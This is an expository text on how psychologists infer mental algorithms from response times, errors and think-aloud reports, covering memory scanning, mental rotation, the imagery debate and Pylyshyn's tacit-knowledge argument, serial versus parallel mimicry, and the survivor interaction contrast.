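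Corbin and Marquer (2008), in *Effect of a simple experimental control*, found that a small change in procedure, requiring people to recall the list after responding, also changes the pattern of reaction times. Sternberg nonetheless still judged serial exhaustive search the best explanation in his 2016 review of the evidence, according to Emory University's *Scanning Short-Term Memory*.

Flat lines do occur in other tasks. In visual search, a single red object among green ones stands out immediately, however many green ones there are. But finding a red circle among red squares and green circles takes longer as their number grows. To explain this, the psychologist Anne Treisman proposed that we detect simple features all at once but combine them by moving attention from one place to another.

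*Cognitive Architectures* describes experiments in which Walter Schneider and Richard Shiffrin trained people to look for targets that never served as distractors. With practice, the number of memorised items stopped affecting their reaction times. The effect remained when the same items were targets on some trials and distractors on others. This supports Pylyshyn's suggestion that practice can turn a series of steps into one fast operation.

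### Turning an imagined object

The steps in a person's method don't have to correspond to separate items. In *Mental Rotation of Three-Dimensional Objects*, Shepard and Metzler (1971) showed eight adults pairs of line drawings of solid shapes, each made of ten cubes joined into an arm with three right-angled bends. They pulled one lever if both drawings showed the same shape and another if the shapes differed. Each person judged 1,600 pairs over eight to ten sessions. On average, 96.8 per cent of the answers were right, and the least accurate person was wrong 5.7 per cent of the time.

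In half the pairs, the shapes were the same but differed in orientation by between 0 and 180 degrees, in steps of 20. Some were rotated in the plane of the picture and others in depth. In the remaining pairs, one shape was a mirror image of the other, so participants couldn't answer by finding a part that only one shape had.

For matching shapes, the average time rose linearly with the angle between their orientations. Everyone took about one second when the orientations were the same and between four and six seconds when they differed by 180 degrees. These times imply individual rates between 36 and 60 degrees per second, so Shepard and Metzler's average of roughly 60 is on the high side.

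A program could solve the same problems without any rotation by following each arm from cube to cube, recording the length of each straight part and the direction of each turn relative to the last one, and comparing the two records. Unlike the participants' times, its time would not depend on the angle between the drawings. A method that compared the flat pictures directly should take longer for turns in depth than for turns in the picture plane, because turns in depth distort the picture in complicated ways. But the participants' times for the two kinds of turn were almost the same. Both results fit the participants' reports that they imagined turning one object until it lined up with the other.

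A straight-line increase in reaction time with angle does not show what people were mentally rotating. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes objections from researchers who thought that people compare the shapes part by part, or who doubted that the task involves imagery at all. Rotating several parts separately could also take longer as the angle grows. The experiment is therefore better evidence that some step in people's method depends on the angle than that they rotate a complete image. Researchers raised similar doubts about experiments in which people scanned imagined maps.

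### Adding and carrying

In arithmetic, the candidate algorithms are easy to list in advance. A child who adds by counting could count out both numbers from zero, start at the first number and count on by the second, or start at the larger number and count on by the smaller. These methods give the same sums but need different numbers of counts.

| Problem | Counting out both numbers | Counting on from the first | Counting on from the larger |
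|---|---|---|---|
| 2 + 6 | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| 6 + 2 | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 + 5 | 8 | 5 | 3 |
| 4 + 4 | 8 | 4 | 4 |

In 1972 Guy Groen and John Parkman compared methods like these with the reaction times of American first-graders. Counting on from the larger number fitted best, at about 0.4 seconds per count. The exceptions were doubles such as 4 + 4, which the children answered quickly however large the numbers were, presumably from memory.

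Adults also take longer over larger sums, which psychologists call the problem-size effect. But Groen and Parkman found that adults' times rose by only about 20 ms per count. At that rate, they would be counting 50 numbers a second, whereas Sternberg's comparison of memory scanning with silent speech implies that people can silently say only about six or seven digits a second. The counting model fitted both groups, but the speed it required made it implausible for adults.

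Groen and Parkman suggested that adults usually remember the sum and count only when memory fails. If memory fails on one trial in twenty and each count takes 400 ms, the average would be 20 ms per count. Later researchers more often explained the effect by memory alone, arguing that people practise small sums more often and retrieve them more easily. On that view, adults need more time for 8 + 7 than for 3 + 2 even though they retrieve both answers in one step. If so, the assumption that each basic operation takes a fixed time fails even in simple addition.

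Average reaction times can also point to an algorithm that a child uses only some of the time. In 1987 Robert Siegler asked children how they had solved each addition problem, and they described several methods. They reported counting on from the larger number in only about a third of cases, yet their average times fitted that method well.

For sums with more digits, carrying adds time and errors. Someone who adds in columns has to carry for 47 + 25 but not for 41 + 31, though both make 72. But a carry happens only when the digits in a column add up to ten or more, and adding digits that large is slow even when there is nothing to carry. To estimate how much time and error carrying itself adds, researchers have to separate its effect from that of adding 7 and 5.

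### The derivational theory of complexity

An instructive failure of this method came from the study of language. In the 1950s the linguist Noam Chomsky proposed that a grammar builds simple sentences first and then applies transformations, rules that turn one structure into another. In an early version of his theory, "The dog chased the cat" needs no optional transformation, "The cat was chased by the dog" needs one to make it passive, and "The cat was not chased by the dog" needs a second to make it negative. Some psychologists inferred that a sentence should be harder to understand the more transformations it needs, which became known as the derivational theory of complexity.

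The early experiments were encouraging. In 1964 George Miller and Kathryn McKean timed people as they silently turned a sentence into another form. Making it both passive and negative took roughly as long as the times for the two separate changes added together. But the experimenters had told people to make these changes, so the times are weak evidence of what happens when someone simply hears a sentence. Passive and negative sentences are also longer, and negation changes a sentence's meaning. Either difference could add time by itself.

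Dan Slobin's 1966 experiment separated grammar from meaning more clearly. People judging whether sentences matched pictures found passives harder than actives when either participant could have performed the action, as when a dog and a cat might chase each other. The extra difficulty largely disappeared for sentences such as "The flowers are being watered by the girl", where only one reading makes sense. The transformation is the same in both cases, so it should have taken the same time.

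Other sentences required extra transformations but were no harder to understand. In the grammars of the time, "The boy was hit" came from "The boy was hit by someone" by deleting the last two words, but listeners do not find the shorter sentence harder. "John phoned the girl up" needed an extra rule to move "up" away from the verb, but it is no harder to understand than "John phoned up the girl". By 1974 Jerry Fodor, Thomas Bever and Merrill Garrett had reviewed the evidence and rejected the theory.

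One possible explanation for the failure is that the grammar listed the wrong operations, and linguists did revise the transformations repeatedly. Another is that the grammar correctly described which sentences are possible but not how listeners work out their structure. Robert Berwick and Amy Weinberg argued in the 1980s that listeners might still use such a grammar if they could carry out several operations at once, so that extra transformations would not add time. The experiments therefore count against the combined assumption that listeners use this grammar, carry out its operations one at a time and take a fixed time for each, but they do not show which part of that assumption is wrong.

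The theory had an advantage over a model adjusted to fit reaction times. Its operations came from linguists' judgments about which sentences are grammatical, so psychologists could not add or remove steps to match the times. Pylyshyn wanted independent constraints of this kind, and here they allowed psychologists to discover that the prediction was wrong.

### Errors and intermediate states

Reaction times are only part of the evidence. *Using Functional Analysis to Explain Cognition* follows Pylyshyn in distinguishing three kinds, which column addition can illustrate. Relative complexity evidence concerns which problems are harder, and includes how often people get each one wrong as well as how long they take. A delay on problems with carries is an example. Error evidence concerns what the wrong answers are, such as an answer that is exactly 100 too small because of a forgotten carry. Intermediate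 state evidence concerns what a person has worked out partway through, and a muttered "carry the one" is an example.

Errors can show how people represent something even when reaction times do not. R. Conrad found in 1964 that people who had read a list of letters tended to misremember them as similar-sounding letters, which suggests that they had stored the sounds rather than the shapes. In a study of very brief visual memory, people mistook E for F more often than F for E. A process that collects features would produce this asymmetry, since a person who misses the bottom line of an E sees an F, but would have to add a line to an F to see an E.

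Allen Newell and Herbert Simon relied on intermediate states in their study of a puzzle in which each letter stands for a digit:

DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT, where D = 5.

A solver can begin with the last column, where 5 + 5 makes 10, so T is 0 and there is 1 to carry. The next column is then L + L + 1, so R must be odd. Newell and Simon recorded one person thinking aloud and drew a 238-point diagram of his progress, including the places where he gave up on an idea and went back. They wrote a program with 14 rules that accounted for about 80 per cent of the diagram. This comparison is much more detailed than a match in total time. But they had derived the rules from the same recording, so the figure does not show how well the program would predict his work on a new puzzle, or anyone else's.

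Thinking aloud works for puzzles that take minutes, but it is much less useful for fast processes. Sternberg's students reported silently repeating the digits. The scan he inferred was about four times faster than silent speech, so he concluded that the repetition was a separate process that kept the list in memory.

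## When response times reflect knowledge instead of mechanism

Sternberg's students could hardly have adjusted their times to suit a theory, because few people have any idea how long it takes to compare two digits in memory. But most people know roughly how long it takes to look from one place to another. If they use this knowledge when they imagine looking, their response times may reflect what they know about looking instead of how their imagination works. Psychologists have argued about this since the 1970s in a dispute called the imagery debate. Stephen Kosslyn holds that a mental image is laid out somewhat like a picture. Pylyshyn held that nobody had shown that images differ in form from the symbolic descriptions he thought people use in other reasoning.

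### Scanning an imagined map

In 1973 Kosslyn found that people who pictured a speedboat and started at the motor took longer to reach the anchor than the nearer porthole. But they also passed more parts of the boat on the way to the anchor, so they might have been going through a list of parts. In *Visual Images Preserve Metric Spatial Information*, Kosslyn, Reiser and Ball (1978) separated distance from the number of parts. They asked 12 students to picture three letters on a line, focus on one end and move to a named letter. The students took longer to reach more distant letters, whether zero, one or two other letters lay in between.

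The best-known experiment in the series used a map of an invented island with a hut, a tree, a rock, a well, a lake, sand and grass. These seven places form 21 pairs, each a different distance apart. Eleven students practised drawing the map from memory until every place was within 0.64 cm of its true position. On each trial they pictured the whole map and focused on one named place, and a few seconds later they heard another word. If that word named something on the map, they imagined a small black speck flying there in a straight line, as fast as it could while staying visible, and pressed a button when it arrived. If not, they pressed a different button.

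The average time was about 1.4 seconds, and it rose in a nearly straight line with distance, with a correlation of .97. Kosslyn and colleagues concluded that images are "quasi-pictorial", meaning that they preserve distances much as perception does, so people take longer to get between places that are further apart. They did not mean that an image has a length in centimetres. A written description can also record that the hut is 9 cm from the well, but the time needed to read it doesn't increase with the distance it records.

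Another 11 students learned the same map and began each trial in the same way, but they only had to decide as quickly as possible whether the second object was on the map. They responded faster, and the correlation between response time and distance fell to .09. Kosslyn and colleagues inferred that distance affects response times only when people scan their images. They also argued against the idea that people search a list in which blank entries mark distance, since that search should have been slower for distant places in this task too.

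### Pylyshyn's reply

Pylyshyn (2002), in *Mental imagery*, explains the rise in response times without a picture-like medium. His argument, which he first made in 1981, can be set out as follows:

1. To imagine an event, in these experiments, is to simulate what it would be like to see it.
2. People know that a speck, or their own gaze, takes longer to cover a greater distance.
3. They can estimate how long a movement would take, and respond after about that long.
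4. The instructions ask them to imagine a movement and to respond when it ends.
5. Response times would therefore rise with distance even if people stored the map as a symbolic description, so the rise is no evidence of a picture-like medium.

Pylyshyn compares this with imagining a performance of the *Minute Waltz*. Someone who finishes in ten seconds has not imagined the performance as asked. The right duration comes from what she knows about the music, so it is not evidence about the form in which her mind represents the music.

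A simple program could produce response times that rise with distance without scanning a map. Suppose it stores the hut at (2, 3), the tree at (5, 7) and the well at (10, 9), in centimetres. It calculates that the tree is 5 cm from the hut and the well 10 cm, using the same number of operations for each. If it then waits one second plus 50 ms per centimetre, it responds after 1.25 seconds for the tree and 1.5 seconds for the well, so its times correlate perfectly with distance. Pylyshyn had rejected models that print their own response times, but here he suggests that people do much the same when an experimenter's instructions call for it.

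He calls the knowledge tacit because people may be unable to put it into words. Participants need to know only what it would be like to see the event, so the argument applies even if they don't guess the hypothesis or try to please the experimenter. Kosslyn and colleagues had used 21 distances partly to make deliberate faking difficult, but participants could still have been honestly trying to imagine the speck realistically.

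### Instructions that remove the distance effect

If participants reproduce the time a movement would take, distance should not affect their response times when the task doesn't involve a movement. Pylyshyn and Liam Bannon tested this with a real map that had a light at each place. Switching on one light simultaneously turned off another. After operating the lights themselves, participants imagined the map and pressed a button when they could "see" the next light come on. Their response times were unrelated to the distance between the lights.

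In another experiment, participants memorised a map, focused on one place and then judged the compass direction between it and a second place. According to *Using Functional Analysis to Explain Cognition*, Bannon had first found the usual rise in response times with distance under the usual instructions. The rise disappeared with the compass question. Pylyshyn says that participants had to focus on the second place because they judged the direction from there back to the first. But in his 1981 account, which the textbook quotes, they gave the bearing of the second place from the first, so it is less clear that they had to shift their focus. In either version, they could have worked out the direction from remembered positions without scanning an image. The flat result therefore also fits Kosslyn's account, for the same reason that the result of his own experiment with quick decisions does.

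A FutureLearn course describes a study in which the maps were identical except for the stated distance between two landmarks, which was 20 miles for some participants and 80 miles for others. Response times increased with the stated distance. A defender of picture-like images could say that people imagined a larger map when the distance was greater, since Kosslyn and colleagues had found that larger images generally take longer to scan. But even then, the difference would come from what people had learned about the distance, because the drawn distance was the same.

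### Cognitive penetrability

In these experiments Pylyshyn applied his test for basic operations, which is that beliefs and wants must not change them in a way that can be rationally explained. A process that fails the test is cognitively penetrable. Learning a fact gives the basic operations something new to work on but does not change the operations. If a new belief changes a pattern of response times, and the change makes sense given the content of the belief, then the architecture alone cannot explain the pattern. The explanation must also include what people are using the architecture to compute.

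The change has to make sense in this way because beliefs can also affect the architecture indirectly. Someone may take a drug because she believes it will help her, and the drug may alter her basic operations. But it would alter them in the same way if she took it by mistake, so the effect doesn't depend on the content of her belief.

Pylyshyn illustrates the distinction with a box that emits long and short pulses. Two short pulses usually come before a single short one, except after the sequence long-short-long-short. The pulses are Morse code for English words, in which two short pulses stand for I, one for E and long-short-long-short for C, so the pattern comes from the spelling rule "i before e except after c" and not from the box's wiring. If the box sent words in a language without this rule, the pattern would disappear without any change to the wiring.

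Pylyshyn argues similarly about colours. People who imagine a yellow filter over a blue one often "see" the wrong colour if they don't know how filters combine, and he expects them to see green once they have learned the principle. If so, the colour in the image depends on what they know rather than on how images encode colour. In his 1981 paper, he argued that both map scanning and mental rotation are cognitively penetrable.

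### Experiments without instructions to scan

Critics of the scanning experiments also suspected that participants were responding to the experimenter's expectations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Demand Characteristics in Imagery Experiments* describes a 1983 study by Intons-Peterson, who led some assistants to expect better performance with imagined objects and others to expect it with visible ones. All the assistants read from the same scripts, yet their participants did better in whichever condition the assistant expected to go better. Videotapes showed that the assistants read the instructions for that condition more slowly and clearly. Jolicoeur and Kosslyn replied in 1985 that scanning times rose with distance whatever the assistants expected. This is a good answer to the worry about expectations, but it does not answer Pylyshyn's argument, because all the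 participants could have known how long looking takes.

Borst, Kosslyn and Denis write in *Different cognitive processes in two image-scanning paradigms* that a study that rules out both explanations must hide the experimenter's interest in time and distance, and must not lead participants to think that they should mimic seeing. Finke and Pinker designed such a task in 1982. Participants saw a few dots, then an empty field, then an arrow in an unexpected place. They had to decide as quickly as possible whether the arrow pointed at a spot where a dot had been. Nobody told them to form an image or scan it.

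Pinker, Choate and Finke (1984), in *Mental extrapolation in patterns constructed from memory*, gave this task to 45 students, with delays of up to ten seconds between the dots and the arrow. For distances from 1.5 to 12 cm, response times rose by about 19 ms per centimetre, with a correlation of .96. But when the tip of the arrow was at the dot's position, responses were unusually slow and 37 per cent were wrong. Pinker and colleagues attribute this to imprecise memory. A small error in remembering where a dot was greatly changes its direction from a nearby arrow, but hardly changes its direction from a distant one.

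They then described the experiment to 48 other students and asked them to predict the results. These students expected response times to rise in a straight line, but did not expect the slow and inaccurate responses at zero distance. Pinker and colleagues took this as evidence that the original participants had not simply acted out their expectations. Pylyshyn replied to an earlier version of this argument that people's predictions about an experiment reveal their theories of psychology, not their knowledge of what seeing is like. He also thought the anomaly at zero distance probably had a separate cause, in which case it would reveal little about why times rose over the other distances.

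Both replies are reasonable, but Pylyshyn's account is much less natural for this task than for the map. The instructions asked for a fast decision and mentioned no movement, so participants had no obvious reason to reproduce the time a movement would take. In a 1983 experiment, Finke and Pinker found that the distance effect disappeared when participants knew in advance where the arrow would appear, although the task was otherwise the same. A scanning theory can explain this, because participants had time to work out the directions of the dots beforehand.

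A weakness of the arrow task is that participants can move their attention across the visible field. *Mental Imagery – Eyes Open and Shut*, a 2020 conference paper, attributes the faster scanning in experiments with open eyes to this. Pinker and colleagues had tried to exclude it by having 16 students keep their eyes closed while a recording gave the arrow's direction and coordinates. The result was much less clear than the one with open eyes. Times rose over the three longer ranges of distance, but they were longer for the shortest range than for the two middle ones, and the students missed 24 per cent of the arrows that pointed at a dot.

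Results from the arrow task may also not apply to map scanning. Borst and colleagues gave both tasks to the same people, using the same pattern of coloured dots. Response times rose linearly in each, but people who scanned quickly in one task did not consistently do so in the other. They concluded that the tasks draw mainly on different processes. If they are right, ruling out tacit knowledge in the arrow task does not rule it out in the map task, where participants imagined a moving spot and could have chosen its speed.

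Borst and Kosslyn (2008) found that the rate at which people scanned mental images was highly correlated with the rate at which they scanned visible patterns, and argued that people represent both in similar ways. This correlation is expected if imagery and perception share a mechanism. Tacit knowledge could produce it only if people knew their own scanning speeds quite precisely, or could at least reproduce them.

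Kosslyn, Thompson and Ganis (2002) maintain that tacit knowledge is at best an incomplete explanation of imagery. Pylyshyn agrees that it does not explain every result, but he denies that the remaining results must come from a picture-like medium.

### What the test can misclassify

New instructions may lead people to use a different process without changing how the original one works. Someone who believes a room is dusty may shut her eyes. What she sees then depends rationally on what she believes, but the belief has not altered her visual system. Similarly, the compass question may have led people to jump to the second place or recall its position instead of scanning. Scanning could still be a basic operation that people use only when it suits the task, in which case Pylyshyn's test would wrongly exclude it from the architecture.

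Pylyshyn replies that defenders of picture-like images must then specify when spatial layout affects response times. He suspects it does so when people think the task includes imagined scanning, which is also when his own account predicts a distance effect. This is a fair criticism of the evidence for picture-like images, but it doesn't show that scanning has simpler parts.

The test can also fail to detect the influence of belief. People may not believe what an experimenter tells them, so a pattern that depends on their beliefs may stay the same, and an experiment can test only a few of the beliefs that might matter. Even a process that no belief affects may consist of many steps. Pylyshyn uses his test to identify the early stages of vision, which presumably include matching the images from the two eyes. Beliefs seem to have no effect on this matching, but the algorithms that Marr and Poggio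 proposed for it involve many operations. So although Pylyshyn treats impenetrability as necessary for a basic operation, it is not sufficient.

### Representing a time profile

Slezak (2002), in *What Happened to the Imagery Debate?*, judged that the debate had made no progress and noted that tacit knowledge was only a direction for a theory of imagery, not yet a theory. Even so, Pylyshyn identified a general problem with inferences from response times. A system that has information about how long something takes can use it to decide when to respond. It can then reproduce the time profile without performing more of the steps that the experimenter is trying to measure.

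The problem is more serious for some tasks than for others. Sternberg did not ask his students to imagine searching a list, and few people would have predicted that response times for "yes" and "no" would rise equally steeply, so tacit knowledge is an unlikely explanation of his results. It is more plausible when a system could have learned the human pattern, as a language model might if it has learned from human writing which problems look hard. Researchers can test for it by changing the system's information about difficulty or duration while keeping the problem the same, as in the mileage study.

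## Different algorithms that produce the same response times

Even when a system has no information about how long a task should take, its response times can fit more than one algorithm. Psychologists call it mimicry when two algorithms predict the same response times. Their standard example pairs a process that handles one item at a time with one that works on all the items at once.

### A parallel process that looks serial

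Suppose someone compares a test digit with n memorised digits and answers when all the comparisons are complete. In the serial version, she makes one comparison at a time, in random order. Each comparison takes an exponentially distributed time with rate v, so it takes 1/v on average and has probability e^(−vt) of still running after time t. The exponential distribution is memoryless, which means that however long a comparison has been running, its remaining time has the same distribution as at the start.

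In the parallel version, she starts all n comparisons together, but they share a fixed capacity. While k of them are still running, each proceeds at rate v/k. The probability that none of the k has finished after a further time t is

(e^(−vt/k))ᵏ = e^(−vt),

which is the same as for the single comparison in the serial version. When one comparison finishes, the others speed up to v/(k − 1). Because the distribution has no memory, the time they have already been running makes no difference, and the wait for the next one to finish again has the distribution e^(−vt). Both versions therefore consist of n independent waits with the same distribution. The total time has the density

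f(t) = vⁿ tⁿ⁻¹ e^(−vt) / (n − 1)!

in both, with mean n/v and variance n/v². With Sternberg's 38 ms per comparison and four digits, the average times are as follows.

| Comparisons left | Serial: time for the current one | Parallel: time each would need at its current speed | Wait until the next one finishes, in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 38 ms | 152 ms | 38 ms |
| 3 | 38 ms | 114 ms | 38 ms |
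| 2 | 38 ms | 76 ms | 38 ms |
| 1 | 38 ms | 38 ms | 38 ms |

Both versions take 152 ms on average, and their response-time distributions are identical, so more trials could not distinguish them. Having both versions stop at a match wouldn't distinguish them either. The matching digit is equally likely to finish in any position, so both would take (n + 1)/2v on average.

James Townsend, an American mathematical psychologist, discovered many such equivalences. He summarised results for exponential systems in *A note on the identifiability of parallel and serial processes* (1971), and he and Dirk Vorberg later proved equivalences for much wider classes of models. In *Serial vs. Parallel Processing* (1990), Townsend points out that Sternberg's arguments against parallel search do not apply to the large class of parallel models with limited capacity. In his view, a straight-line increase in response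 time primarily shows that capacity is limited, whatever the reason.

The remaining comparisons speed up by exactly the right amount whenever a fixed capacity stays fully in use, so assuming this speed-up is less contrived than it might seem. A given amount of work then takes the same total time whether the capacity goes to one item or is spread over several. This holds for other distributions too, and the exponential distribution is needed only to make the intermediate finishing times match as well.

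The two versions more than satisfy Pylyshyn's condition of complexity-equivalence, which requires only that resource use vary in the same way from input to input. Yet they are not strongly equivalent, because whether a system works on one thing at a time is part of its functional architecture. Townsend similarly argues that a parallel machine, whether built from wires, gears or neurons, doesn't become serial just because a serial model describes its response times equally well.

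Some psychologists have preferred the serial interpretation because it seems simpler, but Townsend doubts that it always is. When practice makes response times independent of the number of items, a serial process may have become parallel, or a parallel process may have gained capacity. He finds the second explanation simpler, though others have defended the first. He also worries that researchers who call a process serial by convention will soon treat the label as a finding. Thornton and Gilden write in *Parallel and Serial Processes in Visual Search* that the large literature on visual search remained mostly inconclusive because the usual methods could not distinguish serial from parallel processes.

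Response times that stay flat as items are added are more informative than response times that rise. If they stay flat, it is very hard to argue that the system is doing an ordinary serial search.

### Changing the representation and the process together

John Anderson's 1978 argument about behavioural data extends the problem to what people represent. Suppose that one theory says people store a shape as a picture and apply a process P to it. Let f be a translation from pictures into descriptions that loses no information, so that f⁻¹ recovers the picture. A rival theory can then say that people store descriptions and apply the process

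P* = f P f⁻¹.

P* turns a description into a picture, applies P, and turns the result back into a description. When P* runs several times in a row, the translations between runs cancel out. The rival theory therefore always ends with a description of the picture that the first theory produces, and predicts the same answer.

A theory of mental rotation without pictures can predict the same response times as one with them. On a picture theory, people might turn an image five degrees at a time until it lines up with the other shape. On a description theory, they could store the shape's corners as coordinates and recalculate them for each five-degree turn. Both need 12 steps for a difference of 60 degrees and 24 for a difference of 120, so both predict that response times rise in a straight line with the angle. Anderson concluded that without decisive physiological evidence, psychologists would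 not be able to establish whether mental images are pictures or descriptions.

Frederick Hayes-Roth and Pylyshyn published replies in 1979. One objection to the general construction is that translating takes time. If each run of P takes b seconds and the two translations take d, then c runs take a + (b + d)c seconds instead of a + bc, where a is the time that doesn't depend on the number of runs. As long as d is constant, this makes little difference, because experimenters estimate the time per step from the same data. But a shape with twenty corners may take longer to translate than one with ten. The rival theory would then predict a delay for complicated shapes that the picture theory doesn't, and an experiment could test for it.

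A defender of the rival theory can avoid this prediction by calling P* a single basic operation that involves no translation. Pylyshyn would reply that this claim needs independent evidence about the architecture. That is right in principle, but the requirement helps neither side much in the case of rotation. A program with coordinates can calculate a turn of any size in one step, so a theorist who has it turn five degrees at a time is adding that assumption only to fit the data. The picture theory needs the same assumption, because a picture can also be redrawn at a new angle in one step.

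### From steps to seconds

Buller begins his argument for studying the brain with an extreme case in which rival programs reproduce all of people's answers, including their mistakes. The psychologist Myra Smith told him that real theories never agree so completely. Buller accepts this but wants to know what would in principle justify choosing one program over another.

He considers the measures of difficulty that Pylyshyn suggested. Error rates cannot favour any of the programs, since they all make the same errors as people. Counting a person's steps would help, but psychologists would have to rely on people's own reports, and experiments by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson in 1977 cast doubt on these. Participants often failed to mention what had influenced them, and people who had only read a description of the experiment gave the same explanations as those who had taken part. Anders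 Ericsson and Herbert Simon replied that reports are more reliable when people describe deliberate thinking as it happens. Even then, someone who says she applied a rule of logic cannot report which basic operations let her notice that the rule applied.

A program on paper has a number of steps but no duration, so psychologists have to compare its step counts with people's response times. Suppose one program needs 14 steps for problem A and 10 for problem B, while another needs 10 for A and 14 for B. People take longer over A, which seems to favour the first program. But if the second program's steps take 50 ms each on A and only 30 ms each on B, it predicts 500 ms for A and 420 ms for B, so it also fits the result.

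Many philosophers who think of the mind as a computer also hold that the same kind of mental step can be a different kind of brain event each time it occurs. Buller argues that this view, called token physicalism, gives no reason to expect the same step to take the same time twice. One might reply that if a thousand people all take longer over A than over B, it would be an extraordinary coincidence for B's steps to run faster every time. Buller agrees, but he thinks we can call it a coincidence only if we already expect kinds of steps to be regularly related to kinds of brain events.

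Even a regular relation between steps and time is enough only in the simplest case, where problem A needs all the steps of problem B and some more. If A and B need entirely different steps, a theorist also has to say which brain events carry them out and how long those events take. Theorists could still adjust these assignments afterwards to fit the data, but only within the limits of what is known about the brain.

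Buller takes psychologists' use of response times to choose between theories as some evidence that the regular relation exists. Good results can also support this assumption, even before anyone has identified the brain events. For example, the close agreement between Sternberg's two experiments was some reason to think that he was timing a stable operation.

Different processes can produce identical response times even when their durations are regular, as in Townsend's example, where each process follows the same laws on every trial. Neuroscientists could tell the two processes apart only by finding the events that make up a comparison and checking whether several comparisons occur at once.

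Psychologists also cannot just choose the most efficient program, because, as Buller objects, the brain may not be efficient. Buller cites Sternberg's exhaustive search, but this example is doubtful because such a search may save time. The general objection still holds, since a person may well use a clumsy method that happens to work.

### Chow's charge of circularity

Chow (1994), in *Cognitive Science and Psychology*, objects to using strong equivalence to validate theories. The method he criticizes compares an algorithm from a theorist's analysis with one drawn from what a person says while doing the task, which he calls the protocol algorithm. Strong equivalence between the two is supposed to show that the theory is valid.

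Chow doubts that this protects a theory from circularity, for three reasons. Researchers use the same data as the foundation of the theory and as evidence for it. Nobody has justified the relation between the theory and the standard used to judge it. And the foundation, the standard and the theory are not independent. He adds that psychologists don't know what the mind's basic operations are.

Newell and Simon's program for DONALD + GERALD can be accused of circularity in Chow's sense, because they tested its rules on the same recording they had taken them from. They could reduce the problem by fixing the rules first and then predicting how long the person would take over each part of a new puzzle. The derivational theory of complexity was not circular in this sense, because linguists had supplied its operations without looking at response times.

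The circularity is a fault of some tests for strong equivalence. It would be a fault of the notion itself only if all evidence about basic operations had to depend on the theory under test. Chow's remark about unknown basic operations is harder to answer, because nobody can show that two algorithms use the same operations without knowing what those operations are.

### Experiments that separate serial from parallel processing

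Two processes that produce the same response times in one experiment may produce different ones in another. Suppose two spots, each bright or dim, appear on a screen, and a person presses a button as soon as she detects either one. Assume that detection times are exponentially distributed and that, at full capacity, a bright spot takes 100 ms on average to detect and a dim one takes 200 ms, not counting the time needed to press the button.

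In a serial process, she examines one of the two spots, chosen at random, and responds when she detects it. In a parallel process of the kind described above, she examines both at half speed and responds to whichever she detects first.

| Spots | Serial: average time | Parallel: average time | Serial: no response by 100 ms | Parallel: no response by 100 ms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both bright | 100 ms | 100 ms | 36.8% | 36.8% |
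| One bright, one dim | 150 ms | 133 ms | 48.7% | 47.2% |
| Both dim | 200 ms | 200 ms | 60.7% | 60.7% |

When the spots are equally bright, the parallel and serial processes produce identical response times. They differ when one spot is dim, because the parallel process usually detects the bright spot first, while the serial process starts with the dim one half the time.

Psychologists can look for this difference without assuming exponential times. Let S(t) be the probability that the person has not responded by time t, with subscripts for the brightness of the left and right spots, and calculate

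C(t) = S_dim,dim(t) − S_dim,bright(t) − S_bright,dim(t) + S_bright,bright(t).

This quantity is called the survivor interaction contrast. In the serial process, S(t) is the average of the probabilities for the two spots, so the four terms cancel and C(t) is zero at every moment. In the parallel process, no response has occurred only if both detections are still running, so S(t) is a product of two probabilities. If s_dim(t) and s_bright(t) are the probabilities that the detection of a dim or a bright spot is still running, then

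C(t) = (s_dim(t) − s_bright(t))².

This quantity is a square, so it is never negative, and it is positive whenever brightness makes a difference. It is about 0.03 at 100 ms in the example.

Townsend and Georgie Nozawa used such contrasts in a method now called systems factorial technology, which extends Sternberg's additive factors from average times to whole distributions and covers several architectures. With independent parallel processes, the contrast C(t) is positive if the person can respond when the first process finishes and negative if she has to wait for both. A serial process that must complete both stages typically gives a curve that is first negative and then positive, with equal areas, so the two factors' effects on its average time add exactly. The curves distinguish this process from a serial one that stops after one item, which average times alone would not do.

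These predictions assume selective influence, which here means that the brightness of a spot affects only the time needed to detect that spot. Suppose that brightness also affects the order of search, so that a person who examines the spots one at a time starts with the brighter one on two thirds of the mixed trials. Her average time on those trials is then 133 ms and C(t) is positive, both as in the parallel process.

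If the task requires the person to detect both spots before responding, the parallel process with shared capacity has the same total work to do as the serial one. Both take 200 ms on average for two bright spots, 300 ms for a mixed pair and 400 ms for two dim ones, and their full response-time distributions are the same. This task can therefore distinguish a serial process from independent parallel ones, but not from a parallel one with shared capacity. Townsend, Yang and Burns (2011), in *Experimental Discrimination of the World's Simplest and Most Antipodal Models*, advise researchers to consider three properties besides the architecture: when a process may stop, whether its parts affect one another, and how its capacity changes with the load.

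Comparing accuracy is another way to test whether processing is serial or parallel. Suppose that five items appear together for 200 ms. A serial process can spend about 40 ms on each, whereas a parallel process works on each for the full 200 ms. If the items appear one after another for 200 ms each, both processes can spend 200 ms on every item. A serial process should therefore be less accurate when the items appear together, and so should a parallel process that divides a fixed capacity among them. Experiments of this kind by Eriksen and Spencer in 1969 and by Shiffrin and Gardner in 1972 supported parallel processing instead. Townsend and his colleagues also ran the reverse comparison, showing the items one after another for only 40 ms each, and again found support for parallel processing.

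Whether people compare patterns serially or in parallel can depend on the material. Joan Snodgrass and Townsend compared conditions in which people looked for a pattern in one of two positions, in both, or in either. A serial process predicts that certain sums of the average response times will be equal, but a parallel process does not. The results suggested that people compared complex patterns serially but could compare simple ones in parallel.

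Goulet and Cousineau (2020), in *Cognitive architecture and capacity of the cognitive system responsible for Same-Different judgments*, used systems factorial technology to study why people are faster to judge that two stimuli are the same than that they are different. Twenty people took part in four sessions each. The experimenters blurred some stimuli to slow people down. The design was good, but the blurring had too little effect to support a firm conclusion about the architecture. The experimenters could still estimate capacity, which was limited for most participants.

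### Symbols and neural networks

For decades, psychologists also inferred algorithms from what people can do. In 1988 Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that anyone who can understand "dogs chase cats" can also understand "cats chase dogs". A system that combines symbols according to rules has this ability automatically. Fodor and Pylyshyn rejected the neural networks of the time as models of the mind because those networks did not have it automatically.

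Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, argue that this kind of evidence is now much weaker, because neural networks do many things that once seemed to require symbols. They combine familiar ideas in new ways, for example when a language model writes a Shakespearean poem proving that there are infinitely many primes. About 67 per cent of the sentences in a sample from GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, had a syntactic structure that appeared nowhere in its training data. After training on many small learning problems, some networks can learn a formal language from a few examples.

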